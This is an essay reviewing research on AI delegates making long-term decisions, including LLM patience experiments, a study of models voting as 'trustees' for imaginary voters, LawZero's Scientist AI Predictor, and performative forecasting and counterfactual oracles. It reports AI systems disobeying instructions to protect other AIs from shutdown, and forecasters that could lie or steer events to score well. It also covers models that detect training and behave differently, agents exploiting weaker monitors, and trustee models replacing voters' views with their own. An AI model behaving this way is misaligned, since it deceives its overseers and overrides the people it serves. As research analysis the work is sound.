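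Choukhmane and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the high figure: the model may be paternalistic. If people usually save less than an adviser recommends, it can help to recommend too much. Suppose someone saves 10% of their income and ought to save 15%. If they move halfway towards any recommendation, telling them to save 20% gets them to 15%. An AI delegate that followed the same recommendation would save the full 20% and leave them too little to spend now. A model's past advice could therefore be a misleading guide to how it would act if it controlled the account.

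### Asking a model to be more patient

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can set an AI delegate's patience through instructions. They gave 12 models a series of eight choices between a few cents sooner and a few cents later, and recorded where each model first switched to waiting. They told the models to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others.

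Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini clearly followed these instructions. Grok-3 and one of Google's models gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers from GPT-4o and a small Llama model were scattered. GPT-4o tended to discount the future more when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini were also more patient when asked to act as a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster, which seems sensible. Both work through a problem before answering, as most leading models now do, so current models may well follow such instructions better. But amounts this small are a poor test of decisions about public money.

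Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a calculated pattern to the internal activity of their small Qwen model, which multiplied the odds that it would prefer a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4.

A model's patience can change without anyone asking for it. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite faced the choice once in each of 20 imaginary minutes. Eating earned one point and waiting to the end earned two. Over 19,200 runs, 75.9% of the agents waited to the end, and half of the rest ate at the first step.

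The agents' patience depended heavily on the characters the researchers assigned them. The odds of eating in any given minute were about 66 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. When the researchers removed both the ages and the instructions about craving sweets, nearly all the agents waited. Requiring an agent to question itself before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42%, although the researchers had expected this kind of structure to help agents wait.

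This test is a little closer to real delegation than a questionnaire is, because the agent has to make the same choice repeatedly. But the delay and the reward exist only in the text. The result mainly shows how much a role description can change the way a model weighs future rewards. A company that gives its AI delegate a brisk, impulsive personality to please customers might also get impulsive decisions.

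### Voting for someone else

The fullest study of AI systems choosing on people's behalf, *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), compares language models in two roles from political theory. A delegate votes as the voters would, and a trustee votes for what is good for them. Both cast the vote, so both would be delegates in the sense used for the council's AI, and "mirror" is a clearer name for a model that votes as the voters would.

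GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models then voted on behalf of each person on 15 topics. Ten were contested: the minimum wage, abortion, race and gender in hiring, universal healthcare, sex education, meat, immigration, prison sentences, pensions and housing for homeless people. Experts largely agree on the other five: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Each proposal also had an opposite version, to check whether the votes depended on the wording.

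As a mirror, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each outcome would be for that person, from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version used scores for six five-year periods:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

With α = 1, all 30 years count equally, and with a lower α the later periods count for less. The other version used just two scores, with a weight w on the long term:

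U = (1 − w)u_short + w·u_long

In both versions the trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. (The paper writes the second formula with α as the weight on the short term, so a high α means patience in one formula and impatience in the other.)

One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As a mirror, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored having the policy at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term, and not having it at 75 and 50. The trustee therefore votes no if w, the weight on the long term, is below a half and yes if it is above.

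To measure bias, the researchers asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter in mind. They then counted how often its votes for other people matched that view on the contested topics.

| Contested policies | Mirror's votes that match the model's view | Long-term trustee's votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
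| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

The models' own views were mostly liberal, so the trustees changed Republicans' votes the most. On immigration, the mirrors supported an increase for 59% of voters, while the trustees that favoured the long term supported it for 92%.

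On the topics where experts agree, the same shift looks more attractive. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and the votes of Republican profiles matched the expert position 87% of the time, up from 68%. The models' own views nearly always agreed with the experts on these topics, so a trustee that moves towards its own opinion also moves towards the experts' position. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees can help where the evidence is well understood but risk imposing the model's opinions elsewhere. A town would need to know whether the evidence on a question was well understood before it could tell whether the trustee's choice reflected good judgment or only the model's opinion.

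Greater patience explains only part of the change. As a mirror, GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, another Republican in the study, would probably oppose a government pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it scored the short term at 85 and the long term at 90 with the pension, and at 50 and 40 without it, so it would vote yes even if it ignored the long term. The trustee has replaced Margaret's beliefs about self-reliance with an estimate of her material welfare, which is unrelated to her impatience. A cleaner test of patience would compare a trustee that counts only the short term with one that counts only the long term. Votes moved towards the models' own views as the researchers put more weight on the long term, but the gaps in the table combine the effect of patience with the effect of replacing people's beliefs with welfare estimates.

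Some models often voted for both a proposal and its opposite. As a trustee, Claude Haiku voted to allow genetically modified food for every voter, but also voted to ban it in 86% of cases. GPT-4o mini did much the same. These models seem to have found benefits in whatever was proposed, so a council that asked one of them about the drains might get a yes whether the proposal was to build them or to leave them unbuilt. The larger models were more consistent, though not perfectly so.

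All the voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask Maria or Margaret whether the trustee had served them well. The models are also old now, but the basic difficulty may remain with better ones. Scores for a policy's effects 25 years from now depend on beliefs that no one can check yet, so a model's general opinions can more easily decide the result.

### Who chose the patience?

Developers ask their models to consider the long term. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to weigh users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, respect people's right to make their own decisions, and avoid encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that when a user asks a question such as whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than simply answer.

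This guidance describes a considerate adviser. It would suit the present-biased council, which would, on reflection, endorse building the drains, but it is less helpful for the council with a settled preference for the near term. Neither company's guidance gives a discount rate. That is understandable for conversations about relationships, but a delegate with a maintenance budget needs one. Without an explicit rate, the delegate will use whatever rate its training and instructions produce, and the council will have handed over the decision without choosing how much the future should count. The tests suggest that the rate could vary with the order of the options or the wording of the request.

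These tests all measure a model's answers to questions, not goals it pursues over time. A model that prefers $100,000 in ten years won't spend those years trying to get the money. The answers also can't rule out dangerous long-run goals, since a model could have such a goal and still take $31 today.

In the savings simulation, each year's advice came from a fresh query with no memory of earlier ones, yet the simulated people still built up large savings over their lives. Similar answers, repeated every year, had much the same effect as a patient plan. A system can therefore produce patient results without carrying a long-run goal from one year to the next. But nothing commits such a system to giving the same advice each year, and a change of model or prompt could alter it at any time.

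The trustee formula suggests a way for the principal to choose how patient the AI is. The model estimates the effects in each period, and a few lines of ordinary code apply a weight that anyone can read. The council could set and publish that weight. If it discounted future damage by 2% a year, £16 million of damage in 17 years would count as about £11.4 million and the drains would pass. At 4%, it would count as about £8.2 million and the drains would fail. The council would still have to check the estimates, because an AI biased towards building the drains could raise the predicted damage instead of the weight.

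## Can an AI forecast distant outcomes without pursuing them?

A simple flood model has no aims that could distort its forecasts. It is much less clear that a system capable enough to forecast elections, budgets and how readers will react to its forecasts could also lack such aims.

An AI forecaster trained in the obvious way, with a reward whenever its forecasts come true, could gain from influencing events as well as predicting them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero, explained this problem in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. A system that maximises its future accuracy could gain from lying today if the lie led people to give it more computing power. It could also gain from making the world easier to predict, for example by getting rid of people. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a milder example,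 in which a Brazilian footballer asked to forecast his team's World Cup result predicts defeat and then plays badly to make sure he is right.

A flood adviser rewarded for accurate damage forecasts could have a similar incentive. Damage is easiest to forecast when there is none, so the adviser does best if the council builds the largest drains on offer. It can encourage that by exaggerating the damage the town would suffer without drains. If the council builds them, nobody will catch the exaggeration, because nobody will see what would have happened without them.

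Human text is another possible source of unwanted aims. Language models start by learning to predict what people write, and people write with purposes. Bengio thinks models pick up a drive for self-preservation this way. He also pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. This is very human behavior, and it is hard to see how it would have earned the systems any reward.

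*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) offers some hope, arguing that training is more likely to instil the goal of prediction than most other goals because prediction is such a simple objective. But it also repeats the warning that a model that learns to predict camera footage forecasts only what the cameras will show, even if somebody tampers with them.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, which means favouring some outcomes over others when all else is equal. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. But designers can give a system a preference without meaning to. One of the paper's examples is a classifier whose designers give double weight to one kind of case. If designers gave floods double weight because missing one is worse than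 a false alarm, a forecaster that should report a 25% chance of flooding would learn to report 40%.

### How the Scientist AI Predictor works

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed attempt to build a forecaster without aims. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an illustrative example from LawZero, it gives "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" a probability of 0.05.

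Before training, software would convert every record into either a fact or a *communication act*. Direct measurements (such as river gauge readings), program outputs and proven theorems would count as facts. Nearly everything else would become a communication act, which records only that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For example, a consultant's assurance that an embankment is sound would become "the consultant's 2019 report stated that the embankment is sound", which is true even if the embankment is unsound.

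Training then rewards the model for explaining why the consultant wrote that. The possible explanations always include that the claim is true, but also others, such as that the consultant wanted another contract. A million web pages claiming the Earth is flat would therefore teach the model about the people who write such pages, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape. The same method should keep the model from adopting human aims, because "I don't want to die" becomes evidence about its author instead of a pattern to imitate.

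**The training target.** The Predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner would believe after updating some initial beliefs on all the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, the initial beliefs, which give some weight to every causal theory and more to those with short descriptions. The trained Predictor, Q, can only approximate the posterior, Pₙ, because calculating it exactly would take far too much computing. Q's training loss is zero if it matches Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise.

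For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof or the possible causes of a flood, and Q assigns probabilities to them. Averaging over several sets of statements should improve the estimate, and it leaves reasoning that people can inspect. In Fornasiere and colleagues' design, the Explainer doesn't need to be trustworthy as long as Q is neutral.

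Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest in the limited sense that the effects of its answers play no part in determining them. The answers depend on the prior, the data and the available computing, and they can still be wrong.

Most of the safety case rests on consequence-invariant training. The training loss, the updates to the model and the choice between saved versions must not depend on what the model's answers do to the world. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a conference talk (Bengio, 2025), also rules out rewards for anticipated effects. Even if actual feedback were blocked, such rewards could teach a model to bias today's forecast in ways expected to make later ones easier.

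The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks about them. If the council reads a forecast and builds the drains, that event can enter the training data for a later model, but it can't be used to reward or penalize the model that made the forecast. One possible design splits the training loss into a part that rewards good explanations of the past and a part that applies those explanations to the future. The code prevents the second part from changing the explanations.

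The condition also has a mathematical version, which uses swaps of possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A forecaster satisfies the condition if no such swap changes its answers, and training satisfies it if it never favours a forecaster over its swapped counterpart.

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step. Its chance of moving up equals whatever forecast the model releases, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct once released, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. A model could therefore steer the number to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below +5 and 25% whenever it is above. The mirror-image strategy would steer it to −5. A forecaster that satisfies the condition can't do either, because it has to treat up and down alike. It could still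 steer the number towards zero, since zero is its own mirror image.

The mathematical condition removes many ways of steering, but not all. Bengio and colleagues also admit that the condition is hard to verify from a model's answers and may need relaxing.

A scaffold acts as a guardrail by controlling whether the Predictor's answers are released. It runs the user's question through the Predictor, then has the Predictor estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold returns "no prediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would make at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause the specified harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

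The scaffold also has to choose between forecasts when several would be self-fulfilling, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends independent checks around the Predictor. This seems wise, because the guardrail otherwise relies on the same network that produced the answer.

The guardrail treats withholding an answer as the safe option. That is reasonable for questions about toxins, but withholding a flood warning could do more harm than anything else the system does. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis.

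### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

Even if the posterior is a harmless target, training might produce a harmful model on the way there. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, with its guardrail in place, it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed limit over its whole period of use. Their main theorem is:

νₜ{Q is dangerous} ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that the model is dangerous after t steps of training. If we sort all the models that random initial weights could produce into narrow bands by training loss, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous models in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band.

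If no band starts with more than one dangerous model in a billion, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous model is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of every band after training is at most the product of these two factors, C_bad × R_shell, so the average across bands can't be higher. How useful this bound is depends on how small the two factors are, and nobody can calculate either yet.

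The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of models make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of models that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That number is not very reassuring, because errors in a trained network often have a common cause and so aren't independent. If 1% of models share a misunderstanding that makes them approve all 10,000 replies, then 1% of models are dangerous. The paper presents the number only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But according to an appendix to the paper, dangerous models can stop being rare if the harmful errors lie along directions in which models can vary widely without changing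 their loss.

C_bad depends on what training favours. Random networks play Go very badly. In his talk, Bengio estimated that random play would find a winning strategy with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, assuming that one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves. Training still produces strong players because it rewards winning. The Scientist AI's training doesn't reward harm, so it could produce a dangerous model only by accident.

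This is a good argument against harm that training rewards directly. But training could still lead to harm indirectly, because it rewards skill at predicting people who scheme, and that skill might make dangerous behaviour more likely. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If C_bad were a billion in the earlier example, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

Researchers could refute these claims more easily than confirm them. If they searched among models with similar losses and found many dangerous ones, R_shell could not be small, but finding none would prove little. They could also check whether training signals, such as gradients, predict which models are dangerous. If the signals do, C_bad could be large.

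The wider safety argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data to produce harmful forecasts, and that a perfectly honest Predictor with its guardrail would be safe over the whole period of use. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee safety over that period. If 1,000 answers each raise the odds of harm by 0.5%, and the effects multiply, the odds end up about 147 times as high.

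### What the safety case excludes

The theorem is about hidden goals in the Predictor. It doesn't rule out mistakes with other causes, however harmful. The theorem still holds if the Predictor underestimates flood damage because its data contain no sign that a town's culverts are collapsing, and the council therefore leaves hundreds of houses to flood.

Misuse is also excluded. A forecast of which embankment will fail first is useful to both an engineer and a saboteur. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* proves that, in a broad class of two-player contests, public advice that always lets a defender find the best defence also lets an attacker find the best attack, provided the attacker is at least as good at calculating. In some other games, an AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing only part of what it knows.

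This is a large exclusion by Bengio's own account. He told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably now a more likely catastrophe than an unintended loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control.

Finally, the theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors interacting. Yet LawZero is already working on such agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The basic idea is to use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates.

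### Hidden goals and unspoken beliefs

To predict people well, a network needs some model of how they plan. A planning process could therefore develop inside the network and begin to pursue a goal, even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's written reasoning or have to bias many harm estimates in a coordinated way, and that the training loss penalises every departure from the posterior.

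The penalty could be tiny, though, because a model that answers a billion ordinary questions perfectly and gets a few thousand dangerous ones wrong still has an almost perfect average score. The design therefore reserves a minimum share of the training for questions about harm. That should help, as long as the designers can anticipate which harms to ask about.

A network may also contain information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*, and Bengio accepts that his design only partly solves it. He said in the talk that, with enough data and computing, people can trust the Predictor when it is nearly certain that something is true or false, but it may answer "unknown" even when it has the information to work out the answer. For uncertain events, a user can ask whether the probability is between, say, 60%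 and 70%, which has a definite answer given the prior and the data.

One-sided honesty may be enough for a guardrail, because the scaffold can refuse whenever the Predictor is unsure. It is less satisfactory for an adviser, because a council that asks about its embankment and gets the answer "unknown" can't tell whether the evidence is missing or the Predictor has failed to use it.

When an audience member asked which part of the project might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the Predictor's statements could drift in meaning. For instance, "the town will flood" might gradually come to mean "somebody will report a flood", since the two would nearly always agree in the training data. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen, but he couldn't rule it out.

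### Who decides what counts as a fact?

The approach depends on separating claims from facts, but Bengio and colleagues only describe what the separation must achieve and don't provide an algorithm for it.

Treating doubtful records as claims is a cautious default, but it leaves few confirmed facts outside mathematics and science. Much of what a council needs to know, such as what residents want or whether a contractor is reliable, is available only as people's statements. The model would have to learn what truth means from measurements and proofs, then apply that to subjects where it has been given no confirmed answers. The paper treats the model's ability to do this as an assumption and proposes sensible tests, such as asking about the same statement both as a fact and as a claim someone made, or in different words and languages.

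Even measurements can be hard to classify, since a figure for last year's flood damage may combine gauge readings, insurance claims and an official's guess. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested having existing language models label the data with a little human oversight, and Bengio said the plan was to start with a rough version of this. The approach is practical, but LawZero doesn't trust those models, and some of their errors would end up in the data labelled as fact.

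### Is a prediction just an action with another name?

Some critics think the distinction between predicting and acting is mostly a matter of labels. If someone always makes the chess move that a program rates highest, the program is playing chess, although internally it is still the same seemingly harmless classifier. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an online critique, gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and getting a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it.

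The critics are right that a non-agentic Predictor and a scaffold can together form an agent, and Bengio and colleagues agree. The user can also supply a goal without noticing. The questions "Which move is most likely to win?" and "Which plan is most likely to keep the town dry?" both contain one.

They are less convincing about the Predictor alone. Suppose the council builds drains whenever it expects damage above £10 million without them, then raises the threshold to £20 million. An adviser that aims to keep the town dry has a reason to change its forecast from £16 million to £21 million. A Predictor that only estimates the damage without drains should still answer £16 million, because the new threshold doesn't affect that damage. An inspector could test for this difference by varying the threshold, although a system that recognised the test might behave well only during it.

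### Keeping up with systems that act

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also predicts that LawZero will always be behind laboratories that let their systems explore. It argues that correlations alone can't reveal causes, so an AI that never acts can't learn how the world works without further assumptions. This is a serious point about passive data, but the Predictor's data would include records of experiments by other people and systems. It could learn what happened when towns built drains, for example, without building any itself. It would probably be slower to learn about things nobody has tried, including many of the decisions a town would most like advice on.

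Cost may be the bigger obstacle. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as for current models of the same size, because only the data format and training objective would change. But the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments, which he said would be enough for a proof of concept. A company or a government would have to pay for a leading model. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as described, and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

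The Predictor could be useful sooner as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Bengio thinks a specialised guardrail could use less computing power than the agent it checks, but he warned that a clever agent may find and exploit a weaker monitor's mistakes.

### Experiments so far

The research list on LawZero's website in late November 2026 included no results from a trained Predictor, and the theory paper has no experiments. So there is no direct evidence yet that the design makes a model more honest or preserves its capabilities.

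The one experimental paper on the list studies ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out parts of that activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use the blanking method during training, so a model might detect that it is in training and behave differently. This is a reason to worry about existing models, but it isn't evidence that LawZero's alternative works.

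Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. It could also continue training a leading model with the new data format and objective, then check whether deception falls without a loss of ability. The second approach is cheaper but loses the guarantees, and Bengio thinks an early prototype probably won't meet all the theorem's conditions anyway. Good results would still be encouraging, but they would support the general approach more than the theorem.

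### Forecasts for 2060

Even if the design works and the council gets an honest forecast, the forecast's value depends on how much the past can reveal about 2060. Bengio and colleagues require every question about the future to involve a causal mechanism that has already operated in the past. This is a safe assumption for the flow of water through a pipe, but it is less helpful for rainfall in a climate nobody has measured or the value of houses nobody has built. The underlying laws may be the same, but the data may contain little evidence of how they work in new conditions.

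The accuracy results also describe what happens as data and computing keep increasing. With limited amounts of both, a real Predictor may be confidently wrong on rare kinds of questions. Bengio and colleagues compare this to well-established scientific theories that failed when experiments reached new conditions. Distant forecasts seem particularly vulnerable to this kind of error.

When evidence is thin, a forecast depends heavily on the prior. Suppose floods will cost the town £24 million if a certain theory about rainfall is right, and nothing if it is wrong. Two honest Predictors that see the same evidence but start with different priors can forecast very different expected costs.

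| Prior probability of the theory | After evidence that is twice as likely if the theory is right | Expected damage | After evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if it is right | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | £16 million | 99.9% | £24.0 million |
| 20% | 33% | £8 million | 99.6% | £23.9 million |

The choice of prior hardly matters when evidence is strong, but when evidence is weak, one Predictor's forecast justifies spending £10 million on drains and the other's doesn't, although neither has a hidden goal. Favouring theories with short descriptions doesn't fully settle which prior to use, because the length of a description depends on the language used. An adviser on distant outcomes should therefore show how much its forecast would change under other reasonable priors.

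Long-range advice should also include what evidence would help, but the Predictor won't offer this unprompted. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the past equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and does not try to find out which is right. This is part of what makes it safe, but a good human adviser would probably suggest a rainfall study straight away.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor can also estimate how much an experiment would reveal, so the council, or a scaffold, can ask for that estimate. Suppose a study could settle the rainfall theory before the council has to decide. If the theory has a 67% chance of being right, the council would build without the study and gain £6 million on average. With the study, it would build only if the theory was right and gain £9.3 million on average, so the study is worth £3.3 million. If the chance is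 33%, the council would do nothing without the study, which is then worth £4.7 million. The two Predictors disagree about the drains, but on either forecast the council should be willing to pay up to £3.3 million for the study.

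## What happens when advice changes the future it describes?

If a council hears a flood warning and builds drains, the town may stay dry and the warning will look wrong. Researchers call such a warning a *performative prediction*, because announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Advice meant to correct short-sightedness is intended to be performative, since it does no good unless it changes the council's plans. It is therefore unclear which probability even a perfectly honest adviser should report.

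### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose the chance of a serious flood is 60% without drainage works and 10% with them. A flood would cost £32 million, so the works prevent £16 million of damage on average, as in the earlier examples. The more alarming the forecast, the more likely the council is to act. If the adviser announces a risk of p, the council builds with probability p, and the actual risk becomes:

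0.6(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the adviser announces a 60% risk, the council's reaction lowers the actual risk to 30%. If it announces 30%, the council relaxes and the risk is 45%. The only forecast that remains correct after the council reacts is 40%, the solution of p = 0.6 − 0.5p. Such a forecast is called *self-consistent*.

Like other unconditional forecasts, the 40% is correct but doesn't help the council much. A town with a 40% risk whether or not it builds drains would get the same forecast, and building them there would waste £10 million. Only the two separate figures, 60% and 10%, show that the works are worth £16 million.

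Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it remains correct after it is announced. If a council builds whenever the announced risk is above 50%, and the risk is 10% when it builds and 60% when it doesn't, every announcement is wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that Covid cases will rise, which leads governments to take measures that keep cases down. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome responds to the announcement without sudden jumps.

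### What accuracy scores reward

Rewarding an adviser for accuracy won't usually make it announce 40% either. Forecasters normally get their scores from a *proper scoring rule*, under which reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. A common one, the Brier score, imposes a penalty of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the flood happens and 0 if it doesn't. The guarantee assumes that the forecast can't affect the outcome. In the council's case it can, and the expected penalty is:

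0.6 − 1.7p + 2p²

The expected penalty is lowest at p = 42.5%, when the actual risk is 38.75%. Overstating the risk a little makes the council slightly more likely to build, which moves the chance of a flood further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. This lowers the expected penalty by more than the small error raises it.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, has cases in which only one forecast is self-consistent and a different one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

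For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Such a rule must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near a half. With three or more outcomes, such as no flood, a minor one and a severe one, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but this result also leaves the problem unsolved for questions with more outcomes.

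### When several answers would come true

A higher forecast leads the council to reduce the risk, so at most one forecast can be self-consistent. When a forecast affects confidence, a higher forecast can instead make the outcome more likely, and several forecasts can be self-consistent. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says 10%, investment and effort fall, and her chance really is 10%. If it says 90%, her chance really is 90%. An answer of 80% would also come true, but it is unstable because a slightly different answer would set off a drift towards 10% or 90%.

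All three answers are honest, and nothing in the question favours one over the others. Whichever answer the oracle gives will help decide whether the company survives. Accuracy isn't a sensible way to choose between them, because a self-consistent forecast of 10% and one of 90% have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09, even though they are far from equal for the founder.

If an adviser forecasts that a riverside district will be empty by 2060, lenders and buyers may stay away, which could make the forecast come true. An optimistic forecast could instead attract the investment the district needs to survive.

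An oracle is *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing it. This removes any reason to steer events, but it doesn't always remove the choice between possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that treat the world's latest response as fixed, fit the forecast to it, and repeat. In the council's case, a starting forecast of 60% leads to 30%, 45%, 37.5% and eventually 40%. In a worked version of the founder's case, a starting forecast of 40% leads to about 31%, then 23%, and ends at 10%, while one of 85% ends at 90%. The process doesn't aim at failure, but the starting forecast still decides whether the company fails, so somebody should choose it deliberately.

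### Predicting a world without the prediction

Another remedy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains how to train a *counterfactual oracle* to do this. After the oracle writes its answer, a random device occasionally hides it. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy. Otherwise, the operators switch the oracle off without a reward and read the answer. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody has seen its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if the answer stays hidden.

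In a toy experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors reacted to forecasts. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network had learned to predict profits in a world without its forecasts, so its errors fell to zero when its answers were hidden but not when people read them.

People often want this from a warning. If the council never builds unprompted, the counterfactual oracle answers 60%, which is the risk of doing nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that forecasts of danger ought to be self-defeating. If the council might have built anyway, the answer again mixes two risks. With an even chance of building unprompted, it would be 35%, halfway between the 60% risk of doing nothing and the 10% risk if the council builds.

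Heitzig's more basic objection is that anyone who reads the answer knows that "assuming I never learn this" is false, so the oracle's answer describes a world they aren't in. This is a serious problem for the founder, who wants to know her chances now that her investors have heard the forecast, and it is also a problem for an emergency planner who needs to know how many boats to buy. It matters less to a council choosing whether to build, since the risk of doing nothing is one of the two numbers it needs.

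The practical difficulties are worse over long periods. If an erasure hides the answer and the council asks another oracle, the first oracle can take this into account and predict a world in which people do read an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. For a flood in 2060, that would mean decades in which neither the council nor, presumably, its insurers could ask any capable AI about the town's risk. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by making the erasures happen only in the oracle's model of the world, so the town never loses a real forecast. But then nobody observes an erased case, and the answer's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the model.

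### Reporting a range, or choosing by a published rule

Heitzig would rather keep the influence and take away the choice. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one number. The set must be exactly what could happen if readers took any part of it as their answer, or ignored it, and acted accordingly. If f(C′) is the probability that results when people act on C′, the condition is:

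C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The oracle reports the smallest set that satisfies this. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest set always exists, so the oracle has no choice about what to report.

If the oracle has to report an unbroken range, and the council reacts to the middle of that range and doesn't build when it hears nothing, the oracle reports "30% to 60%". The risk is 60% if the council hears nothing and 30% if it hears "60%", and every range within those limits leads to a risk that is also within them. The report is correct and free of manipulation, but it is even less useful than "40%", and it doesn't include the 10% risk that the town would have with drains.

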